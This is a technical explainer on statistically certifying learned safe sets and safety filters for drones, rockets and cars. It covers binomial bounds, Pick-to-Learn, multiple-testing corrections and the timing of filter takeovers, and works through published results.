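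The bound is an average over the claimed set, so it can be low even when one region is dangerous. Suppose the drone's network is exact up to 9 m/s but its output is 0.3 m too high above that speed. Correcting this error with the iterative method removes 1.6% of the safe set. If the engineer instead leaves the threshold at zero and runs a million tests, about 1,800 fail, ε is 0.22% at β = 10⁻¹⁶, and no safe states are lost. But every failing state lies above 9 m/s, where 2.7% of the claimed states are false-safe, so this choice benefits a drone that usually flies at 5 m/s but not a racing drone.

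### Retraining on the results of rollouts

Counting failures leaves the shape of the set as it was. A set bounded by a contour of the learned value will include failing states and leave out good ones wherever the learned value ranks states in the wrong order. The best possible ranking is by the policy value itself, since the states with a positive policy value are exactly those from which the policy succeeds. Lin and Bansal therefore retrain the network to predict the policy value:

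1. Draw random states, run the policy from each, and record the policy values.
2. Continue training the network on these results, with a loss that punishes overestimates more than underestimates.
3. Keep the version of the network that does best on a separate validation set.
4. Choose a claimed set from the retrained values and test it on new states.

The loss is a weighted average of squared errors. Overestimates have weight 1 and underestimates have weight 0.001, so an overestimate of 1 m adds as much to the loss as an underestimate of about 32 m. Suppose the network must give two states the same value, and the policy clears the obstacle by 1 m from one state but falls 1 m short of clearing it from the other. With equal weights, the network would learn a value of 0 for both. With Lin and Bansal's weights, it learns −0.998 m, which keeps the failing state out of the set but also excludes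 the safe one.

The validation step uses a single number, the highest retrained value of any failing state in the validation set. This is the shift that the iterative method would need, so a lower number usually means a larger certified set. The number is a noisy guide because it depends on one extreme state, but a poor choice at this stage can only make the certified set smaller, since the guarantee comes from the final tests.

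The policy still follows the slopes of the original network, and the retrained network is used only to choose which states to include in the set. Any states gained are therefore ones that the policy could already handle but the set from the original value did not include. The table shows the share of the state space in the certified set, with ε = 0.01% and β = 10⁻¹⁶.

| Problem | State variables | Before retraining | After retraining | Gain |
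|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars | 9 | 0.782 | 0.80 | 2.3% |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 0.334 | 0.366 | 9.58% |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0 | 0.19 | from nothing |

For the cars, the set changed most visibly where the third car is between the other two. Escape from that position depends on all three cars at once, and Lin and Bansal suggest that safety there is harder to learn.

Most of the rocket's gain came from one corner of the state space. Runs that start there exit through the bottom of the network's training region before they reach the landing zone. The network had no reliable values from outside that region to pass back, so its values in the corner were wrong. But they ranked neighbouring states in the right order, and the policy still landed the rocket. Grid solvers have the same problem at the edges of their grids.

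The no-go zones turn the landing into a reach-avoid task. The rocket has to reach the pad without hitting an obstacle 100 m high and 10 m wide to its left or dropping below the pad's altitude. No contour of the original value met the 99.99% target, although the policy succeeded from about a fifth of the space or more. As with the 40-dimensional benchmark, the policy was useful but the learned value could not certify it. Retraining seems most worthwhile in such cases. It adds little for the simulations it takes when the learned value is already good, as for the cars. Each result comes from a single trained network, so the exact percentages may differ in another training run.

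### Choosing among thresholds

The binomial bound assumes one set, fixed before the tests. In practice, an engineer wants the largest set that meets a target ε, and may break this assumption by trying many thresholds on one batch of tests. The engineer calculates ε for each threshold from the number of tests whose learned value lies above it and the number of failures among them, then picks the lowest threshold that meets the target.

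This weakens the guarantee, because any threshold can look better than it is by chance, and the engineer picks from the ones that look good. Vincent and colleagues explain the effect with 100 identical policies. An engineer tests each policy with new simulations, calculates a bound for each, and chooses the policy with the lowest bound. Because the policies are identical, the lowest bound reflects only the luckiest batch of simulations, and it holds only if all 100 bounds do. If each bound holds with probability 1 − β, the chosen one holds with probability (1 − β)¹⁰⁰, which is about 0.003% for β = 10%.

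Thresholds tested on the same batch share most of their runs, so their errors tend to occur together and the true risk is smaller than in that example. However much the runs overlap, the total risk is at most the sum of the risks for each threshold, just as it is at most the sum over the rounds in the iterative method. With m thresholds, that sum is at most mβ, so the engineer divides β by m before calculating ε to keep the total within β.

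The effect depends almost entirely on the size of β. The table takes 50 thresholds, ε = 1% and no failures.

| β for one threshold | Total risk without correction | Tests for one threshold | Tests with β divided by 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁶ | at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3,666 | 4,055 |
| 10% | no guarantee, since 50 × 10% exceeds 100% | 230 | 619 |

When β is 10⁻¹⁶, as in Lin and Bansal's work, skipping the correction makes no practical difference, because even a thousand thresholds would leave the total risk at 10⁻¹³. When β is 10%, skipping it leaves no guarantee, and applying it takes 2.7 times as many tests. Vincent and colleagues use a slightly milder correction, 1 − (1 − β)^(1/m), but with these numbers it gives 0.21%, compared with 0.20% from dividing β by the number of thresholds, m.

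The number m has to include every threshold the engineer was prepared to choose, not just the few that appear in a plot. The simplest way to ensure this is to write down a grid of thresholds before the tests. Alternatively, the engineer can choose the threshold with one batch of tests and certify it with a new batch, and then β does not need to be divided.

An engineer who fixes k first can also set the threshold directly from the data, which is how conformal prediction is meant to be used. The engineer draws N states from the whole state space, runs the policy from each, sorts the failing states by learned value, and sets the threshold at the (k + 1)-th highest value. With k = 0, this is the first round of the iterative method. By the ranking argument, with confidence 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of all states both fail and lie above the threshold.

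That share is measured against the whole state space, so the engineer must divide it by the fraction of the space the set covers. For the drone, whose claimed set fills 85% of the space, an ε of 0.1% becomes 0.12%. For the quadrotor flying through a gate, whose claimed set fills only 3.7%, the same ε becomes 2.7%.

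## Choosing which states to test

All the guarantees so far depend on test states drawn at random, and most random states lie too far from the boundary to reveal much. When only a few rollouts are feasible, testing near the boundary and correcting the model after every result can reveal more, but those guarantees no longer apply.

Machine-learning researchers call this way of choosing what to test active learning. *Active Learning for Estimating Reachable Sets for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Chakrabarty, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) uses it to reduce the computation needed to estimate a reachable set. Approximate Pick-to-Learn, a method from Deglurkar and colleagues, reshapes a learned set using a few dozen chosen rollouts and then gives a probabilistic bound on how often the result is wrong.

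### Why chosen tests break the usual guarantee

The binomial formula works only if each test state is drawn at random from the claimed set, so it doesn't apply to states chosen near the boundary. Suppose a local error in the learned value function makes the drone's policy fail from a patch of states far from the boundary that makes up 5% of the claimed set. An engineer runs 1,000 tests close to the boundary, and all pass. With β = 1%, the formula gives ε = 0.46%, less than a tenth of the true share of failing states.

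Random tests within a fixed band along the boundary support a guarantee only for that band. To cover the whole set, the engineer would still have to test the rest of it at random, which is where most of the original tests fell.

Correcting the model after each test causes a second problem. A flexible model can be fitted to agree with every state tested so far, so its success on those states is no evidence about any others. If it has memorised 50 tested states, the formula still gives ε = 4.5% at β = 10%, however inaccurate the model is elsewhere. Lin and Bansal's iterative method avoids this by drawing new states in every round, but active learning is supposed to avoid that extra testing.

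### Pick-to-Learn

Research on data compression offers a way around both problems. If a procedure builds a model from a few examples and the model correctly predicts all the others, those others are evidence of its accuracy, even though the procedure used them too. *The Pick-to-Learn Algorithm* (Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti, 2023) adapts any learning method to work this way. The engineer needs N random labelled examples and a starting model.

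1. Check the current model on every example that is not yet in the training list.
2. If it is right about all of them, stop.
3. Otherwise, move the example with the worst error to the training list, retrain the model on the list, and go back to step 1.

Anyone who has only the final list of k examples can run the same procedure on it and get the same model. This makes it possible to count the ways in which the procedure could mislead. Take one particular group of k examples. The model they produce doesn't depend on the other N − k, which therefore serve as independent tests. If that model is wrong for more than a share ε of all possible examples, it passes every one of those tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^(N − k). There are C(N, k) groups of this size, so the probability that any of them produces such a model is at most

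C(N, k) · (1 − ε)^(N − k).

With 4,000 examples, 38 picks and a total risk of 0.01% spread evenly over the possible values of k, this argument gives ε = 5.6%.

Campi and Garatti (2023), in *Compression, Generalization and Learning*, obtain a much lower figure by using one more property, called preference. Deleting an example that the procedure never picked changes nothing, because the worst example at each step is still there. The procedure therefore picks the same list from any dataset that lies between the list and the full data. In its current form, the bound is the ε that solves

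[ C(N, k)(1 − ε)^(N − k) ] / [ Σ (m = k to N − 1) C(m, k)(1 − ε)^(m − k) ] = β/N.

The numerator is the simple count from before. Dividing by the sum lowers ε from 5.6% to 1.8% in the same example. The equation bounds the probability that adding a new example to the picked ones would change the list. An example that the final model gets wrong always changes the list, so the model's error rate can't be higher than that probability.

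No formula based on preference alone can give a tighter bound. Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026) prove this in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* with a contrived procedure. It sorts N random numbers between 0 and 1, compares each in turn, smallest first, with a rising series of thresholds, and keeps numbers until one is not below its threshold. If the thresholds are slightly above the bound, the bound fails whenever the procedure keeps fewer than N numbers, and the probability of this can be made arbitrarily close to β.

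A procedure with more structure, such as the level shift, can still have a better bound. Suppose an engineer runs the policy from 1,000 random states and sets the threshold at the highest learned value of any failing state. In Pick-to-Learn's terms, this procedure has picked one example, so the general formula gives ε = 0.90% at β = 1%. The ranking argument for thresholds gives 0.46% for the same data.

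### What the method gains when every example has a label

The usual alternative to Pick-to-Learn is the held-out test, in which the engineer trains on part of the data and applies the binomial formula to the rest. In the 2023 paper, each method had 1,000 images of handwritten digits for both training and certification. Pick-to-Learn produced a model that misclassified 7.2% of new images, with a guaranteed upper bound of 14.3%. The held-out test produced a slightly worse model, which misclassified 7.9%, but gave a tighter bound of 12.9%. It also took five seconds, while Pick-to-Learn took two minutes.

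The gain was clearer in a reachability problem. In *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025) used 2,000 simulated end states to estimate where a forced oscillator ends up after 100 seconds. They compared Pick-to-Learn with a held-out test, setting both to guarantee a miss rate of at most about 3.4%. Pick-to-Learn's set had an average area of 0.362 and missed 0.7% of new end states, while the held-out test's set had an average area of 0.405 and missed 2.7%. Using all the data to draw the set evidently helped, although the guaranteed limit was nearly five times Pick-to-Learn's true miss rate.

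These experiments had labels for all their examples. Each label used to calibrate a vehicle's reachable set takes a rollout, and Pick-to-Learn can't find the worst example without labels for all of them. Applied directly to a pool of 4,000 states, it would need 4,000 rollouts to pick 38 states.

An extended version, P2L+, lets the engineer choose examples by any rule, such as closeness to the boundary, and stop at any time. Paccagnan and colleagues then add the number of errors among the remaining examples to the number of picks. With 38 picks and 62 remaining errors out of 4,000, k becomes 100 and the bound rises from 1.8% to 3.8%. But this version also requires a label for every example, because the remaining errors must be counted.

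### The approximate version, step by step

Deglurkar and colleagues replace the unknown errors in the pool with estimates, and use a small labelled sample to correct the estimates. An error here means that the model gets the sign of the policy value wrong, in either direction. With the settings for their two-dimensional tests, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. **Pool.** Draw 4,000 random states and leave them unlabelled.
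2. **Calibration sample.** Draw 112 other random states and run the policy from each.
3. **Starting model.** Fit a model h to the learned value and 40 further rollouts.
4. **Estimated error.** Give every state x a number a(x) = 1 − |h(x)| / max |h|, which is 1 on the model's boundary and falls to 0 where the model is most certain.
5. **Correction.** For each calibration state, let e be 1 if the model is wrong there and 0 if it is right, and compute the score |e − a| / (0.1a). Take the 108th lowest of the 112 scores as λ. The corrected estimate for any state is a + 0.1λa.
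6. **Stopping rule.** Stop if the corrected estimate is below 0.3 for every state left in the pool.
7. **Choice, rollout and refit.** Otherwise, run the policy from the pool state with the highest corrected estimate, add the result to the training list, refit the model, and return to step 4.

The model is a Gaussian process, whose predictions stay close to the measured values at tested states and return to its starting estimate farther away. A Gaussian process is much faster to refit than a neural network is to retrain, and it can adjust the boundary locally, which a level shift can't do.

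The stopping rule needs an adjustment because a state on the model's boundary always has a = 1. With thousands of states in the pool, the highest estimate would never fall below 0.3. Deglurkar and colleagues therefore multiply a by another 0.95 in every round. They call this an engineering solution and argue that it preserves the guarantee because step 5 recalibrates the estimate each time.

### The theorem and its terms

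Let k be the number of chosen states. Then, with confidence at least 1 − β_C − β_D,

share of all states that the model gets wrong ≤ ε_pick(k) + α + t.

The proof divides the states that the final model gets wrong into two groups. In the first group, the corrected estimate is 0.3 or more. If such a state had been in the pool, the run would not have stopped when it did, so the state would have changed the list of picks. Pick-to-Learn's formula bounds the probability of such a change by ε_pick, which rises with the number of picks and falls as the pool grows.

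In the second group, the model is wrong but the corrected estimate is below 0.3, so the estimate has missed the error. Conformal prediction limits how often this happens. λ is the 108th of 112 scores, which leaves out the four highest, in line with the chosen error rate α of 5%. The tolerance t, 3 percentage points, allows for chance variation in a finite sample. β_C and β_D are the risks that the calibration sample and the pool, respectively, are unrepresentative. They are set at 10% and 0.01%, so the overall confidence is just under 90%.

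### The drone race

Deglurkar and colleagues tested the method on the race in which one drone tries to overtake another before a gate. The policy and its learned value cover all twelve state variables, but each calibration covers only a slice of that space. In the two-dimensional slices, the overtaking drone's horizontal position varies and the other ten variables stay fixed. The three-dimensional slices add its altitude, and the four-dimensional slice adds one component of its velocity. A guarantee for a slice applies only to races that start with those fixed values, so none of the results certifies the twelve-dimensional set.

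The two- and three-dimensional slices each had two versions. In Slice 1, the overtaking drone flies forward at 0.7, which was common in training. In Slice 2, it descends at 0.5 with no forward speed, which was rarer. Every experiment used ten random seeds.

| Variables in the slice | Pool | Calibration states | α + t | ε_pick | Total bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 112 | 0.08 | 0.019 to 0.020 | 0.099 to 0.100 |
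| 3 | 4,000 | 93 | 0.15 | 0.019 to 0.022 | 0.169 to 0.172 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 112 | 0.20 | 0.012 | 0.212 |

Most of each bound is α + t, which the engineer sets in advance. In two dimensions, α + t alone would keep the bound at 0.08 or more even if the algorithm picked no states. Deglurkar and colleagues relaxed α and t for the larger slices because the model was harder to learn there and runs would otherwise have needed more rollouts. This raised the rate of errors in both directions.

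ε_pick also gives the number of states the algorithm chose. In the two-dimensional Slice 1, an ε_pick of 0.019 corresponds to about 38 states. The 112 calibration states and the 40 rollouts for the starting model bring the total to about 190, so the algorithm actively chose only a fifth of them. In four dimensions, it chose a little over 50 states, for a total of just over 200.

### When the algorithm stops

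The published settings make the stopping rule very simple. When the model is right about a calibration state, e is 0 and the score is a / (0.1a) = 10, whatever the value of a. After a few rounds of decay, a is below 0.5 everywhere, so every wrong state scores more than 10. From then on, if at most four of the 112 calibration states are wrong, λ is 10 and the corrected estimate is 2a. The highest a in the pool starts near 1 and falls to 0.15 after 37 rounds of decay, which brings the estimate below 0.3.

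If five or more calibration states are wrong, λ grows as fast as a shrinks, so the highest corrected estimate stays near 1 or above however long the decay continues. In practice, the algorithm runs for 37 rounds and stops at the first round from then on in which at most four calibration states are wrong. This fits well with the reported bound, which implies about 38 states. The limit is eight wrong states out of 93 in three dimensions and 15 out of 112 in four dimensions.

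Deglurkar and colleagues compared boundary sampling with a version in which a(x) is a random number, so that the algorithm picks states at random from the pool. Both versions needed a similar number of rollouts, and in the two-dimensional Slice 1 both had a bound of 0.099. They describe this result as seemingly counterintuitive. The probable explanation is that the decay sets the same minimum number of rounds for both versions, and the check on the calibration states is the same.

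Boundary sampling tended to produce lower false positive and false negative rates than random sampling. Choosing states this way therefore improved the model but did not change the guarantee.

The compression argument also seems to contribute little to the guarantee in these experiments. After 37 rounds, a is at most 0.15 both inside and outside the pool, so with λ = 10 no state can have a corrected estimate of 0.3 or more. The first group in the proof is then empty, and α + t alone covers all the errors. A simple count of errors supports the same conclusion. For a model fixed in advance, four errors among 112 random states give a binomial bound of 7.0% at 90% confidence, or 8.0% at 95%, both below the theorem's 9.9%.

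### The reused calibration sample

The conformal step assumes that the model doesn't depend on the calibration states, but this doesn't quite hold because the algorithm uses the same 112 states in every round. Deglurkar and colleagues acknowledge the dependency but call it "quite weak", since the model learns only from states in the pool, and cite their experiments as support. Drawing a new sample in each round would remove the problem, but 37 rounds would then need more than 4,000 rollouts.

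The size of the effect can be calculated here. The correction multiplies the original estimate by the same factor for every state, so the calibration sample doesn't affect which state is tested next, apart from random tie-breaking. It only affects when the run stops. Deglurkar and colleagues count a run as failed after 70 rounds, so it can stop at any of 34 rounds, from 37 to 70.

This is the same problem as choosing among thresholds on one batch of tests, and the same correction works. Dividing the 10% risk by 34 and allowing four errors gives a bound of 11.4%. In two dimensions, the reuse loosens the bound by a few percentage points, and the corrected figure is close to the published one. A different formula for the estimate could let the calibration sample affect the picks too, and the correction would then fail.

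Excluding failed runs affects the comparison more than the guarantee. A run that never stops gives no guarantee that could be false. But runs fail when too many calibration states stay wrong, so the failed runs probably have the least accurate sets. Deglurkar and colleagues compare their method with others only on the seeds for which it stopped in time, so its reported error rates describe the more favourable cases.

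### What 0.099 allows

The theorem bounds both kinds of error as a share of the whole slice, whereas Lin and Bansal's methods bound only false-safe states, as a share of the claimed set. If the claimed set fills a fifth of the slice and all the errors are false-safe, a bound of 0.099 allows 0.099/0.2, or about half of the claimed set, to be unsafe. If the true set filled less than 9.9% of the slice, a model that classified no states as safe would satisfy the bound.

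Nothing suggests that the actual sets were nearly that bad. Deglurkar and colleagues checked them against rollouts from a grid of states and report that their method balanced the two error rates better than the baselines, which sometimes had a low rate of one kind and a high rate of the other. But they measured this balance on this example, and an engineer relying on the theorem alone would not know how the errors divide between the two kinds.

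The table gives the bounds for Slice 1 and the four-dimensional slice. Deglurkar and colleagues tried Lin and Bansal's second method, which accepts some failures, with eight sample sizes from 50 to 1,000 and ten thresholds from 0 to 1. They reported four selections from the results.

| Method | 2 variables | 3 variables | 4 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate Pick-to-Learn | 0.099 | 0.169 | 0.212 |
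| Iterative method | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Counting failures, lowest bound | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| Counting failures, smallest sample | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.026 |
| Counting failures, lowest threshold | 0.035 | 0.040 | 0.203 |
| Counting failures, median bound | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.111 |

The first row is not comparable with the others because the denominators differ. If the claimed set fills a fifth of the slice, the iterative method's 0.05 is 1% of the slice. However, only the first row limits the number of safe states left out.

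The counting method's lowest bounds come from using the most tests and selecting the best of 80 combinations. Each combination's bound uses a β of 10%, so the engineer has to divide β by 80 to account for the selection. If 1,000 tests find no failure, this correction raises the bound from 0.23% to 0.67%, still far below 9.9%. The counting method does worse in Slice 2, where the contours of the learned value are irregular and any threshold high enough to exclude the unsafe states also excludes many safe ones.

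The row for the smallest sample is inconsistent. Its published bound is 0.016, which takes at least 143 tests at β = 10%, but the smallest size listed is 50, and 50 tests without a failure give a bound of 0.045. The next size listed is 200, which gives a bound of 0.011 with no failures and 0.019 with one, so an average over seeds could come to 0.016. But Deglurkar and colleagues also write that only this baseline used fewer samples than their method, which needed about 190. That fits 50 tests, not 200. The published bound and sample count therefore probably come from different runs, so the row is a poor basis for judging which method needs fewer tests.

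### Other ways to use 190 rollouts

If about 200 independent tests of a fixed claimed set produce no failures, an engineer can state ε = 1.1% at 90% confidence. This bounds false-safe states much more tightly than 0.099, for about the same number of rollouts. But testing this way doesn't change the set, and a result with no failures is likely only if the set is already good. If 5% of the claimed states were unsafe, 200 tests would almost certainly find some of them.

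The engineer can also combine the two approaches, using chosen tests to reshape the set and random tests to certify it:

1. Fit the starting model with 40 rollouts.
2. Choose 38 more states near the boundary, one at a time, refitting after each. Fix this number in advance.
3. Freeze the model. Draw 112 new random states from its final claimed set, run the policy from each, and apply the binomial formula.

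The total is again 190 tests. If none of the 112 tests fails, ε is 2.0% at 90% confidence. With one failure it is 3.4%, and with four it is 7.0%. The guarantee applies to the claimed set itself, however the engineer chose the first 78 states. If the 112 states were instead drawn from the whole slice, and the claimed set filled a fifth of it, only about 22 would fall inside the set. Even if none of those 22 tests failed, ε would be 9.9%.

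This method applies the holdout test of Dietrich and colleagues to a set that has been reshaped by actively choosing states. The engineer learns the result only at the end, and if it is disappointing, must return to step 2 and use another 112 states. Approximate Pick-to-Learn instead keeps choosing states until the calibration sample looks good enough. The certificate also doesn't cover safe states that the set leaves out, which would need a separate sample from outside the set.

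Saving rollouts matters little in the race, because each rollout is 30 steps of a simple simulation and a thousand more would take very little compute. Active choice should matter more when each test is a real flight or a slow, detailed simulation, but Deglurkar and colleagues leave hardware tests to future work.

The other uncertainty is the number of state variables. Neither the theorem nor the size of the calibration sample depends on it, which Deglurkar and colleagues note is counterintuitive. However, more variables make the stopping rule harder to meet. In four dimensions, the algorithm took over 50 rounds on average, even with a limit of 15 wrong calibration states instead of four, although the decay would have let it stop at 37. In all twelve dimensions, a few dozen rollouts would probably correct only a small part of the boundary, and many runs might never stop.

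## Using a calibrated set to steer a vehicle

Random tests weight every claimed state equally, but a moving vehicle visits some states far more often than others. A safety filter lets the normal controller drive until the learned value falls to a chosen level, then takes over. Every takeover therefore begins at the edge of the claimed set, where most false-safe states lie.

### Why the average misleads at the boundary

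Suppose ε is 0.1% and every false-safe state lies in an outer layer that holds 1% of the claimed set. Up to 10% of that layer may be unsafe without violating the guarantee. For the drone and the wall, such a layer is about 17 cm deep. A randomly sampled test state falls in it once in 100 draws on average, but a drone whose normal controller keeps flying toward the wall enters it on every approach.

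The failure rate in use can be much higher than 10%. For the network that overestimates the value by 0.3 m everywhere, 1.6% of the claimed set is false-safe. But the filter doesn't intervene until the learned value reaches zero, when the true value is already −0.3 m, so the drone hits the wall every time. If the network makes this error only above 9 m/s, just 0.18% of the claimed set is false-safe, but every approach above 9 m/s still ends in a crash.

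Lin and Bansal's iterative method makes these crashes milder but may not prevent them. In the earlier example, it left the threshold 7 mm too low. A filter that took over exactly at that threshold would let the drone hit the wall at about a quarter of a metre per second on every approach. An engineer therefore has good reason to make the filter take over somewhat inside the certified boundary.

### Testing the outer layer separately

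The engineer can also test the layer on its own:

1. Choose the learned value at which the filter will take over, and the depth of the layer above it.
2. Draw random states and keep only those whose learned value lies in the layer.
3. Run the induced policy from each, count the failures and apply the binomial formula.

With β = 10⁻¹⁶, 36,823 tests without a failure show that at most 0.1% of the layer is unsafe. Random tests of the whole claimed set would require an ε of 0.001% and 3,684,118 runs to show the same thing, because only one run in 100 would start in the layer.

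Only 1 in 100 claimed states lies in the layer, but finding enough of them for a batch takes only about a second at the speed Jang and Xiao measured. Covering the rest of the set needs another 36,823 tests. The total is 73,646, slightly fewer than Lin and Bansal use in a single round.

The test is harder to pass because failures are concentrated in the layer. When a test fails, the engineer must either accept a weaker bound or raise the takeover level. In this example, raising the level removes 1% of the claimed set for each layer given up.

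The result is still an average, now over the layer. In general, if the vehicle visits no part of the claimed set more than c times as often as uniform sampling does, its failure rate is at most cε. For takeovers spread evenly over the 1% layer, c is 100, which gives 10% again. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that such ratios are hard to evaluate in practice, particularly in high-dimensional spaces. The engineer can avoid estimating c by simulating many independent missions and testing the state at the first takeover in each. The binomial formula then bounds the failure rate for first takeovers in missions like those simulated.

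### Takeovers between control updates

A filter checks the state only at intervals. If it checks every 0.1 s, the value for a drone coasting at 10 m/s falls by a metre between checks, six times the depth of the 1% layer. The drone can therefore be safe at one check and unable to avoid failure by the next.

Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, calculates how much earlier the filter has to act. The method treats the backward reachable tube as a new failure region and finds every state from which the vehicle could enter it within one interval under the worst control and disturbance. For a drone that can only coast or brake, the worst control is coasting, so the takeover point moves back by 1 m at 10 m/s and 0.2 m at 2 m/s. A uniform margin would have to be 1 m at every speed.

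Borquez tested this on a simulated car driving at 0.3 m/s among four round obstacles, with a planner that ignored them. Each entry is the number of safe runs out of 100.

| Time between updates | Takeover at the original boundary | Takeover at the expanded boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 11 | 67 |
| 0.2 s | 5 | 82 |
| 0.3 s | 6 | 85 |
| 0.4 s | 6 | 86 |

The value function was computed on a grid and the simulator matched the model exactly, so learning errors played no part in these collisions. The expanded boundary did not prevent all of them because the safe controller also holds each command for a full interval, while the tube was computed for a controller that can change its command continuously. The remaining collisions had median depths of 6 to 16 mm, less than the grid spacing of 2 cm, so grid error may have contributed as well.

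Another filter, by Tabbara and colleagues, checks the learned value of the state that the normal controller is about to reach. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, let the value fall by at most about three times its current amount per second. If a drone is flying at 10 m/s with a value of 2 m, its value can fall by at most 6 m per second, so it must brake at 2 m/s² or more. The required braking rises to the drone's maximum as the value approaches zero. Such a filter intervenes earlier and more gently, but it also lets the vehicle settle close to the boundary.

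### From ε to failures per flight hour

ε bounds a share of starting states, so it has no unit of time. Multiplying it by the number of control steps does not give a failure rate either. A filter that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so an ε of 0.1% would seem to predict 36 failures. But successive states in a flight are closely related, and a policy that succeeds from one of them also handles the states that follow on the same run.

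A better calculation starts from takeovers:

failures per hour = takeovers per hour × share of takeovers that end in failure.

If the filter takes over 20 times an hour and 10% of takeovers fail, the drone crashes twice an hour on average. If 0.1% fail, it crashes once in 50 hours. Flight logs or simulated missions can provide the takeover rate. Measuring the failure rate requires tests from the states where takeovers really happen, with the vehicle's actual sensors and delays and the wind it flies in. The total crash rate also includes crashes without a takeover, such as hitting an obstacle that the sensors missed.

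The engineer can also measure the failure rate directly. If failures occur independently at a constant rate, then after H hours without a failure the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/H per hour. Showing that the rate is below one failure in 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours without a failure. The vehicle, the software and the kind of flying must stay the same throughout those hours.

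### Calibrating the switch and certifying whole runs

Tabbara and colleagues calibrate the moment of takeover first and then test the complete system. The first stage has four steps:

1. Simulate many runs in which the filter switches to the learned safe policy whenever the learned value of the predicted next state is zero or less.
2. Pick one random state from each run, run the safe policy from there, and record the value it achieves.
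3. Score the state by how far the learned value exceeds the achieved value, or give it a score of zero if it does not.
4. Choose an error rate α and find q, the level that a share α of the scores exceed. From then on, switch whenever the learned value minus q is zero or less.

Tabbara and colleagues tested their method on a simulated highway with ten state variables. A car has 200 time steps to overtake the vehicle ahead and avoid one coming the other way. Its normal controller drives straight on and doesn't avoid other vehicles. They trained five networks by reinforcement learning, identical except for their random starting weights, and calibrated each with 10,000 states. The table gives the results for α = 6%. A violation means that the car collides or leaves the road.

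| Filter | Correction q | Runs with a violation, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23 |
| Network 1 | 1.61 | 4 |
| Network 2 | 2.37 | 11 |
| Network 3 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Network 4 | 1.04 | 2 |
| Network 5 | 1.16 | 3 |
| All five, choosing again at every step | – | 2 |
| All five, keeping one network per takeover | – | 3 |

The larger a network's correction, the more violations it had. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that a large correction makes the safe policy take over far from danger, in states that were rare in its training, where it may act unpredictably. A simpler explanation is that a large q means the policy often does worse than its network predicts, and taking over earlier does not fix a poor policy. Across other values of α, more cautious switching did not steadily reduce violations either, although 50 runs are too few to show a clear trend.

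The ensemble did about as well as its best members, even with the weak second network included. But the normal controller keeps driving as long as any one of the five corrected values is positive, so a single network's overestimate can delay a takeover. The calibration of the separate networks does not carry over to the ensemble, because each network may overestimate by more than its own q in 6% of cases, and at least one of the five could do so in up to 30%.

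A second stage is necessary because switching changes which states the car visits. The calibration states came from runs that switched at zero, while the deployed filter switches at q. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that this may violate the assumption behind the first stage. Even without the shift, a 94% guarantee for a single predicted state would give little assurance over 200 consecutive steps.

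In the second stage, the engineer freezes the filter, draws new starting situations from those expected in use, runs the complete system from each and counts the runs that fail. The binomial bound applies to this count without the disputed conformal proof. At 95% confidence, two violations in 50 runs, as for the better ensemble, would give a bound of 12.1%. A bound of 1% would require at least 299 runs with no violations.

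This certificate is much closer to a failure rate in use, because it counts failed overtaking manoeuvres instead of bad states. At three overtakes an hour, 12.1% would allow about one violation every three hours. The certificate holds only for this normal controller and for traffic that keeps its lane and speed, as in the simulation.

### When the controller changes again

If the engineer uses the second-stage results to adjust q, the states the vehicle visits shift again. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) states that, in adaptive cruise control, a filter changed on the basis of calibration data needs fresh calibration or a separate bound on the shift.

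*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) bounds how much the calibration score can rise when the policy changes. It assumes that the rise is at most a known constant times the largest difference between the old and new policies, and adds that amount to the safety margin. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a similar offset for controllers that change from one episode to the next. Engineers then don't have to repeat the tests, but they do have to know the constant, and a cautious estimate could make the margin very large.

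Other road users can also shift the data. If a car keeps a larger distance after calibration, nearby drivers may cut in more often. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) therefore looks for a margin at which other road users' behaviour settles, so that the margin remains valid after they react to it.

A filter can also adjust its takeover level while driving. The method in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) compares the learned value before each step with an updated value after it, and takes over earlier if the two disagree. It guarantees a limit on how often, on average, the vehicle takes actions that the learned value rates as unsafe, but not on how often the vehicle actually fails. If the network's values were 0.3 m too high everywhere, they would still be consistent from step to step, so this check would probably miss the error until the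 drone was almost at the wall.

### Wind and sensing errors

A value function trained for a fixed wind limit may fail when the wind changes from place to place. In *From Space to Time*, Tonkens, Yip and colleagues (2025) instead train one for wind that grows over time. In flight, the drone estimates how hard the wind is pushing it and how fast that push is growing along its path. Suppose the push is 1 m/s², is growing by 0.5 m/s² each second, and could reach 3 m/s². The drone then has four seconds to return to a region, such as the open sky above a city, where it can stay safe even when the wind is at its strongest.

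In 50 simulated flights between buildings, this method had violations in 2% of flights when it used a value function computed on a grid and in 34% when it used a learned one. A learned value function that assumed constant wind had violations in 90% of flights. The increase from 2% to 34% was largely due to learning errors, and many of the violations in that 34% happened outside the windy areas. A calibrated takeover level might have prevented some of them. Assuming the worst wind everywhere prevented every violation, but the drone often never left its starting region.

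Tonkens and colleagues also flew a Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone, five times with each method. The drone never crashed with their method and crashed four times with the constant-wind version. They added the disturbances to the drone's position readings because real gusts upset such a small aircraft too much. The flights tested the software on a real drone but did not test the drone's response to real gusts. Five flights without a crash are also compatible with a crash rate of up to 45% at 95% confidence.

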